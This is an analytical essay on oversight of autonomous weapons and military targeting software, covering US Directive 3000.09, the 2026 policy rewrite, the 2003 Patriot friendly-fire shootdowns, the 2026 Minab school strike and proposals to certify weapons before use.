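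In February 2025, the Pentagon published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. It advises programme managers and testers on matters such as choosing data and testing a model before and after engineers install it. Together, the guidebook and the manual cover most of a weapon's development, but the guidebook is advice and cannot stop a weapon from entering service.

### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

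Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three groups of weapons from senior review. The largest consists of weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only equipment as targets. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The third group, which could include some jammers, consists of weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

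Local defence is exempt for a good reason. Missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and the people at risk from a late response are on the ship or base being defended. But the equipment these weapons fire at can have people inside it. In 2003 Patriot, a supervised air-defence system, shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. They do not go through the additional review by three senior officials who did not develop them.

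The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably matters most, because software such as Maven, which helps US forces choose targets, may influence more strikes than the invented drone would. Maven does not count as a weapon because a person or another weapon carries out the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

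CSIS has the stronger case where operators have little time to question the software. If a program proposes 500 targets a day and a team spends one minute on each, the team needs more than eight hours just to look at them. The program's error rate then matters about as much as a weapon's would. The department could limit senior review to software that proposes targets, since reviewing every map and logistics program would be wasteful.

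Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, so target-selection software would be harder to leave out than under the American directive. JSP 936 requires teams to assess ethical risks and covers each stage from planning through development and testing to use. Each major defence organisation must also have a senior officer responsible for its AI. Like the American directive, however, JSP 936 is internal policy that the ministry applies to itself.

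In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if any of the officials who conduct it requests this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed this waiver in March 2026. Even with a waiver, the military must test the weapon and review its legality. But the directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. A waiver that expired after six months would let troops use the weapon in an emergency without making the exception permanent.

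### Who approves, and what the public knows

The officials who sign off on an autonomous weapon are more independent than a close colleague of its developers would be. They do not work for the team that built it, and any one of them can refuse to sign. But they all belong to the department that wants the weapon, and they answer to the same defense secretary. Although the FAA has often been too close to Boeing, it does not depend on the 737 MAX for its own operations, as the Pentagon depends on its weapons to fight.

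The operational test office provides some further independence. Congress created it in 1983 so that the people developing a weapon would not also judge its tests, and its director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests, evaluates whether the weapons it monitors have met them, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It has a seat on the working group but does not sign the senior approvals.

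In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that an internal review had found redundant work. Some of the work may have been redundant, since the services also have their own test agencies. But the office had issued Manual 5000.101 only months earlier, and checking independent data sets for many learned systems takes more specialists.

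Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the senior reviews work. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet required a senior review under its rules (DefenseScoop, 2023). Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the department had started the process but that the details were classified.

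The 2019 statement means that the directive's review procedure had no record of success at that point. Supporters of the directive cannot name a weapon that the reviewers rejected or sent back for more tests, so they lack evidence comparable to the decades of flights that supporters of DO-178C can cite. The statement does not show that the Pentagon ignored its directive, because the Pentagon may have developed only semi-autonomous and exempt weapons.

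Congress gets more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the defense secretary must report to the defense committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the directive changes, the secretary must tell the committees within 30 days and explain why. Some secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who knew the drone's error rates could design better decoys. The Pentagon could still publish how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected and exempted, and how many waivers it had granted.

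### Certification the military already uses

The US military already requires strict approval before its aircraft are used. Its services certify the airworthiness of crewed and uncrewed aircraft using criteria in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516. As in civil aviation, each certification covers a particular configuration within approved limits. Engineers check the structure, engines, flight controls and software. They also check that a missile will leave the wing without hitting the aircraft, but they do not check whether it will select the right target.

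The directive requires developers to follow MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, and a hazard that could kill someone is in the worst severity category. Under the standard, past data cannot establish the probability that software will fail, which is close to Butler and Finelli's conclusion, so engineers instead consider how much control the software has. If it controls something that could kill, and nothing else can intervene in time, it falls into the most critical of five levels. The developer must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

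The invented drone would probably belong at that level. Engineers could follow the standard for the code that arms the warhead, but analysing the neural network's code would reveal little about which trucks it recognises. The standard still ties the evidence a program needs to the harm it could do, which the directive does not. Any high risk that remains also needs a senior official's acceptance.

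The military may find it easier to accept strict rules for airworthiness because crashes kill its own crews and destroy its own aircraft, whereas many victims of a mistaken attack would be foreign civilians. There is also a practical obstacle, because engineers know much more about testing a wing than about testing target recognition against an enemy who uses decoys.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

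On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to its rules.

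Annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. By comparison, DO-178C replaced a version that was 19 years old. How the rewrite changes the senior reviews matters more than how often the directive is rewritten, and the memorandum does not mention those reviews. Officials could use the order to set numerical thresholds and pre-approve certain updates, or to widen the exemptions.

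The memorandum's one strong rule on change control requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This would stop a vendor from retraining the drone's network overnight. The same passage bars companies from being able to disable such a system. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

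The government is right that a company should not be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. But the maker may also be the first to learn that its product is unsafe. In aviation, Boeing has to report a dangerous fault, and the FAA decides whether to ground the aircraft. If the new directive takes power away from companies, it should require them to report faults, and it should name an official who must act on those reports.

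The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but none of its published orders uses the term. It also limits waivers for certain companies' contracts to one year and requires agencies to report those waivers within 30 days. Those rules would be sensible models for the waiver of senior review.

### What Congress may add

Several members of Congress want to write rules for military AI into the annual defense authorization act. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, which would bring in some of the software the directive now excludes. In Air & Space Forces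 Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called this extension a "big change".

The Senate committee also proposed a repository of AI incidents. This could supply the feedback that the directive lacks, but its value would depend on what counts as an incident. Like the reporting that American officials proposed in 2020, a repository limited to suspected violations of the law could miss malfunctions. If units also reported malfunctions and near misses, testers could see whether the same error was occurring in several places.

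It is unclear from the negotiated bill which of these proposals will survive. In the 8 December print of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the research and testing part has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of the office's annual reports and an alternative route for testing. The section headings in that part mention neither Directive 3000.09 nor an incident repository, but Congress may have put such provisions elsewhere in the bill. The annual report on autonomous weapons, for example, comes from Section 1066 of the 2025 act, far from the sections on testing.

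In the 2026 act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A common framework would make it easier to compare two versions of the drone's network, but someone would still have to decide which results were good enough.

### The case for speed

The best argument against strict prior approval is that delay can also kill people. If an enemy starts jamming the drone's navigation and a software update would restore it, every week of review leaves troops exposed to radars that the drone should have destroyed. A rushed update might cause mistaken attacks, but so might an old version that no longer works as its testers expected. Clinics face the same problem when they must keep using software that its maker knows how to improve.

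The Pentagon is acting on this argument. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued corrected guidance in November 2026 to reform the slow process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many such weapons defend bases and would already be exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them. For those weapons, the delay must have another cause, such as contracts, budgets or ordinary testing.

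There is also little public evidence that the directive has delayed anything. If no weapon needed senior review before March 2019, the reviews could have delayed one before then only by discouraging developers from proposing it. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits, and that experts saw the flowchart and the working group as help for developers who did not know how to get approval. Developers may have lost more time to confusion about the rules than to the rules themselves.

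However, the number of reviews could grow quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and adapt them rapidly. Three senior officials could not study every software update for hundreds of drone types. The Pentagon also wants the command to have powers like those of a military service, including over acquisition. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review, so the rewritten directive should state who submits the new command's weapons.

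Wood and Hamilton, who write on military AI, propose embedded advisers. An adviser working beside the drone's engineers could notice in the first month that the training pictures included no ambulances and point this out while they were still easy to add. A reviewer who found the same gap two years later would have to delay the weapon or accept the risk. American officials suggested something similar for legal advisers in 2020.

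Embedded advisers would probably save time and prevent many mistakes, but they would not replace independent review. Boeing's delegated staff also worked beside the engineers, and a concern one of them raised about a single sensor never reached the FAA. An adviser to the drone team would need a way to take a warning directly to the operational test office or the senior reviewers, and a superior outside the programme to decide their pay and promotion.

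## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the radio equipment that American forces used to recognise friendly aircraft performed poorly in many exercises, but nobody fixed it. During the war Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. Patriot's software picked out targets, and crews were trained to trust it. In February 2026, on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. In that war, software helped officers assemble a target list far longer than they could have managed by hand.

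### How a Patriot battery identified its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a few soldiers watch a screen. The computer follows each object the radar detects, which soldiers call a track, and classifies it mainly by how it flies. The measurements it uses include speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A track heading straight for the battery might be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals to destroy the radar emitting them.

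The battery also uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder replies to automatically. Aircraft in Iraq used several modes of IFF, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes. Patriot's software nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

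The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Patriot's job there was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general anti-aircraft task, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying their Tornado back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As they began their descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

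The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, so a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The airmen could have followed a procedure for aircraft without IFF if they had known about the fault.

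The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They could look at the symbol and query the aircraft's IFF, but both checks were already compromised. Mode 4 was working in the battery but not in the Tornado, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

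A person therefore took the decision to fire, but had almost no independent information to base it on.

On 24 March another battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. His anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but injured nobody, Fox News reported. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews who had to manoeuvre violently and radio for help to make a Patriot break its lock.

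On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, and investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary gave no more detail, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado and killed its crew had followed the rules, so better discipline would not have prevented that shootdown.

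### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft), or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the system misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as an enemy missile. That rate would look excellent in a test report. The table applies it to the war in Iraq and to the kind of war for which a largely automatic system is better suited.

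| | Heavy missile attack (invented) | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Enemy missiles, all recognised | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly aircraft misclassified | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft | 0.02% | 31% |

A crew that trusts every alarm will almost always be right in the heavy attack, but in Iraq, with identical software, nearly one alarm in three would be triggered by a friendly aircraft. This is a base-rate problem, because an alarm's reliability depends on how common real missiles are as well as on how often the software errs.

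The nine missiles are only those that Patriot engaged, and Iraq launched more. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that crews held fire on six others because of where they would land, according to Central Command. If those six also count as correct alarms, the share of alarms that were friendly aircraft falls to about one in five, which is still far too high for a crew trained to trust the screen.

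The real error rate is unknown. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but many sorties never went near a battery, and some misclassified aircraft probably survived because a crew waited. The Board argued that the 60 or so batteries in the field may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen somewhere.

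### What the tests missed and what changed

The Board's public summary does not describe Patriot's pre-war tests, and its full report is classified. The available evidence suggests that the Army had not prepared for this mix of traffic. The Board found that the software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq, and the British inquiry found that crews had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

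More testing of the ordinary kind could not have shown that misclassifications were rare enough. A 90% chance of completing 41,000 sorties without a misclassification requires an error rate of about one in 390,000. By the 3/n rule used for the runway network, testers would need nearly 1.2 million error-free flights to demonstrate that rate.

But instead of choosing flights at random, testers can recreate problems that occur in every war, such as failed transponders, missing codes and late equipment. If the Army had flown one jet towards a battery on a landing approach with its transponder off, it would probably have discovered that the criteria were too broad. An operating envelope for Patriot could then have required a working data link and current codes before a crew fired at a target solely because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. A battery without them might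 have had to wait longer before firing or switch off its radar, and either would have been risky under a real attack.

The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and linking air-defence systems so that a battery would not be "very much alone". It also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. These supporting changes matter most, because a picture of the surrounding air traffic might well have saved the Tornado's crew, while just giving the soldiers another button would have done little. The Board expected Patriot to merge with a newer system by about 2015, so some of the improvements would take a decade.

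Britain moved faster on the parts it controlled. Its air force planned an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and it was carrying out the recommendations by May 2004. But Britain could not change the criteria in an American computer, so it could only have its liaison officers follow up with Central Command.

### The strike on Minab

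The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and it was brightly painted and given playgrounds. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area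 visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The label had therefore been wrong for about ten years, and publicly available images gave reason to doubt it.

The main targeting software in the war was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into a single view of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and generates attack plans, including which munitions to use, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer explained in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but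 did not create targets directly, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. He also said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that targets were legitimate.

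Speed alone does not explain the mistake. If an analyst needs half an hour to check the latest satellite picture of one target, 63 analysts could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. Staff could have checked fixed sites, such as naval bases, before the war. The Pentagon would have had to make the check compulsory and assign enough people to it.

### What caused the strike

Officials have published no finding that AI caused the strike. Unnamed officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. Semafor's sources also blamed people, who had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new pictures with old ones.

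Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. The headline goes further than these findings, because relying too much on a program is a human mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

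Two more specific accounts describe information that existed but was not used. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted the change at the site, but that the note was missed because the systems holding the data were not connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws and pointed to its analysts' thorough work. Both accounts could be true even if Maven did not malfunction.

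Maven's accuracy at recognising objects probably mattered less than some critics assume, because a program that identified every building in Minab correctly could still have passed on a database entry that wrongly listed one of them as military. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and under 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are two years old, and they measure object recognition, not the accuracy of the database.

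Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon's choices in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She recalls two earlier strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. The two positions are compatible, because an old mistake in a database does more damage when planners draw on the database 1,000 times in a day.

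An automatic comparison with public maps might also have helped to prevent the strike by flagging the school for a person to look at. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the results of early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm rose after the AI was introduced, although this does not prove that the AI was responsible.

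### Why software that only recommends avoids weapon review

Maven falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it only makes recommendations. Rules already cover the missile and the officer who approves the strike. Engineers test whether the missile reaches its coordinates, lawyers review whether its warhead is lawful, and the officer must judge whether the target is military. At Minab the missile apparently went where its planners sent it, so a review of the missile would have found nothing wrong.

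These arrangements leave out the list of targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that one entry in 200 is wrong. An officer who approves 1,000 entries without further checks will order five wrongful strikes. She will also see 199 sound recommendations for every bad one, which gives her good reason to trust the list and little practice at finding its errors. Training had taught the Patriot crews a similar trust. The program affects her decision through what it shows her, what it leaves out, and how quickly the next entry arrives.

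One can reasonably argue against reviewing such software as a weapon. Officers have always used maps, intelligence files and staff advice, and some of that advice was wrong. Requiring senior review of every program that influences a strike might leave officers with older and worse databases.

The American exemption for software that advises doctors suggests a narrower rule for targeting, based on whether the officer can see the date and source of the intelligence and has time to question them. A program would fail this test if it displayed a target without the age of its latest picture, or if it displayed the date but the officer had only 86 seconds to question it.

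The reported alerts suggest that certification should also require a system to stop when its inputs are inadequate. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform warned users about old intelligence but let them continue, whereas IDx-DR gives no result for a poor photograph. A warning that users can dismiss works only if they are willing to slow down, and they are probably least willing on the first day of a war.

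### Who investigates, and who hears the result

Civil aviation separates the people who investigate a crash from those who fly or approve aircraft. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the FAA decides whether to ground a fleet. Under international rules, investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible. Indonesian investigators met that target for the Lion Air crash, but Ethiopian investigators took more than three years to publish their report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

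| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | An RAF board, with parallel US Army inquiries | US military | A general from outside Central Command |
| What the public received | A six-page summary after 14 months | A brief summary after 20 months | No findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months later |
| Who could restrict the system | US commanders | US commanders | The Pentagon and its commanders |

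The Tornado inquiry shows the value of an investigator who does not own the system. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to a US military news release, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but it also listed the classification criteria, the rules themselves, the firing doctrine and the battery's isolation as contributory factors. The RAF had lost two men, which gave it a strong reason to look for other causes. It also had a stake in the findings about its own transponder, but it recorded that fault plainly.

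The victims at Minab have no such representative inside the investigation. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, and KEYT reports that a US official told CNN the Pentagon wanted a body unattached to the agencies involved in the strike. But lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The command that carried out the strike therefore controls the next step. The US official said the delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so investigators needed to look further.

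This explanation is plausible for a database error that began around 2016, but has become harder to accept over time. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) found that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In October Bloomberg reported that the findings would be withheld until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an account hostile to the administration. O'Connor wrote on 26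 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

Militaries have real reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew Patriot's exact criteria could design a missile that the computer would classify as an airliner, and one who learned the IFF codes could pose as a friend. A report on Minab might reveal how the United States gathers intelligence on Iran while the two countries are still fighting. Delay can have other causes. In White's case, a spokeswoman said that the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings and that the family had to hear them first, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that British inquiries into other deaths in Iraq waited for the military police to finish, and one took 28 months.

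These reasons justify withholding details more than withholding conclusions. The British summary said publicly that the criteria were too broad but did not print them. The Pentagon could likewise disclose how old the picture of the school was, whether anyone dismissed an alert, and how many other targets had labels of the same age. Other armed forces that use similar databases could then check their own.

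The power to halt a system's use is harder to transfer from civil aviation to the military. Grounding an aircraft costs an airline money, but switching off Patriot in March 2003 would have exposed troops to missiles that the system was destroying. Commanders could still have narrowed its use after the Tornado was lost, for example by forbidding crews to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles without confirmation from battalion headquarters. Had that rule been in force earlier, it might have saved the Tornado, but it probably would not have saved White, because the software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Those who hold the power to halt use may also fail to exercise it in time, as the FAA did when it left the 737 MAX flying after its first crash.

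The Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record", which gives a system long-term status and funding, in March 2026, within weeks of the strike and before the general had submitted his findings. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, reports this and objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave harm to civilians. A complete pause during a war would be hard to defend if planners had to return to slower tools with the same faulty database. A restriction would have been easier to defend. Central Command could have suspended strikes on any fixed site last reviewed more than a year earlier until an analyst had looked at a new image of it, much as the FAA restricted automatic landings near 5G transmitters.

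## The proposal to certify autonomous weapons instead of controlling each use

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and hardly any information. Mary Cummings, who flew F/A-18 fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics, doubts that anyone in that position can exercise meaningful human control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. People would first judge the target and the weapon against strict criteria, and the weapon could then attack without anyone approving the attack at the time. This is a demanding version of the lifecycle claim, because Cummings specifies what people must prove when they make the early judgment.

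### Two mistakes made under human control

Cummings first objects that nobody has settled what "control" means. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, but that person may be 4,000 miles from the target. It might mean that a person watches until impact and can abort, but that person would have only a few seconds to make a hard decision. In April 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) partly blamed the lack of an international agreement on governments' insistence on using this phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

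One of her two examples of human error is from northern Iraq, where American F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. On 14 April 1994 their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

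Cummings calls this a high-uncertainty attack because the targets were moving and unknown. She cites research showing that people under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information. Even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act.

In the other example, a US Air Force satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. It killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

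This attack should have involved little uncertainty, since a warehouse does not move and planners usually have days or weeks to study such targets. The pilot brings the bomb to the release point while watching for enemy missiles, but does not choose the target or authorise the strike. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do the pilot's job from more than 1,000 miles away without fatigue. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

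The Belgrade example supports her less well than the Black Hawk one, because the planners were not in a hurry and still chose the wrong building. A more accurate weapon would only have hit that building more reliably. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have been a similar mistake. The Black Hawk case is better evidence that people identify targets badly under pressure. But an autonomous fighter that relied on the same controller would not have known that the helicopters had permission either, and would have had to recognise a Black Hawk by itself.

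### What Cummings wants certified

Cummings divides certification into two layers. In the first, a senior official certifies that a target is legitimate under the law of war and states the conditions under which it remains legitimate. In the second, engineers show that the weapon is more likely than a human to succeed in identifying and attacking such a target. She thinks the Tomahawk missile already passes for fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving targets, or targets that appear during a battle, a weapon would have to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, reacting to unexpected events and obeying the rules of engagement. It would also need protection against hacking.

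Testing weapons against a human standard is much more practical than testing flight software. Suppose, for illustration, that human crews wrongly attack in 2% of realistic test scenarios. By the 3/n rule, 150 independent scenarios without an error would show with 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is no higher than the human rate, and about 1,500 would show that it is no higher than a tenth of that rate. An armed force could run that many tests, whereas nobody can test flight software for three billion hours. The result would apply only to wars that resemble the scenarios.

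Cummings also writes that the United States indemnifies weapon makers against accidents on the battlefield, and that governments should ban this policy, especially for autonomous weapons. Makers and armed forces would both have to certify their weapons to international standards that do not exist yet. The ban on indemnification is important because certification alone can shield a company, as FDA approval shielded Medtronic from many patients' lawsuits. Makers could fairly object that they do not choose where an army fights. A reasonable compromise would make them liable for failures inside the certified operating envelope and leave the armed force responsible for uses outside it.

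In 2019 Cummings thought that no weapon relying on machine learning could pass the second layer. She showed that an image-recognition program could identify a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not in unusual ones, such as a bus lying on its side. Those results are seven years old, so they explain her caution but are weak evidence about current systems. She also argued that if a weapon proved better than people, commanders would be obliged to use it.

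### What self-driving cars add

Cummings (2026) repeated her call for certification in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, using evidence from crashes in California in 2023.

| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| The car probably braked for an obstacle that did not exist | 50% |
| The car handled someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% |
| The car failed to detect something | 10% |
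| The car detected everything but planned badly | 7% |

Developers had anticipated only the last two types, which made up 17% of the crashes. They discovered the others after the cars were on public roads. Cummings therefore argues that simulation alone cannot show how a weapon will fail, and that governments should build physical test ranges for military AI.

These shares do not show that self-driving cars crash more often than people do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published analyses in which its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A machine can fail in ways its makers did not expect and still be safer than a person, which is a good reason to compare it with people. But Waymo collected this evidence over years of ordinary use, and an autonomous weapon will not have a comparable record before it is first used in war.

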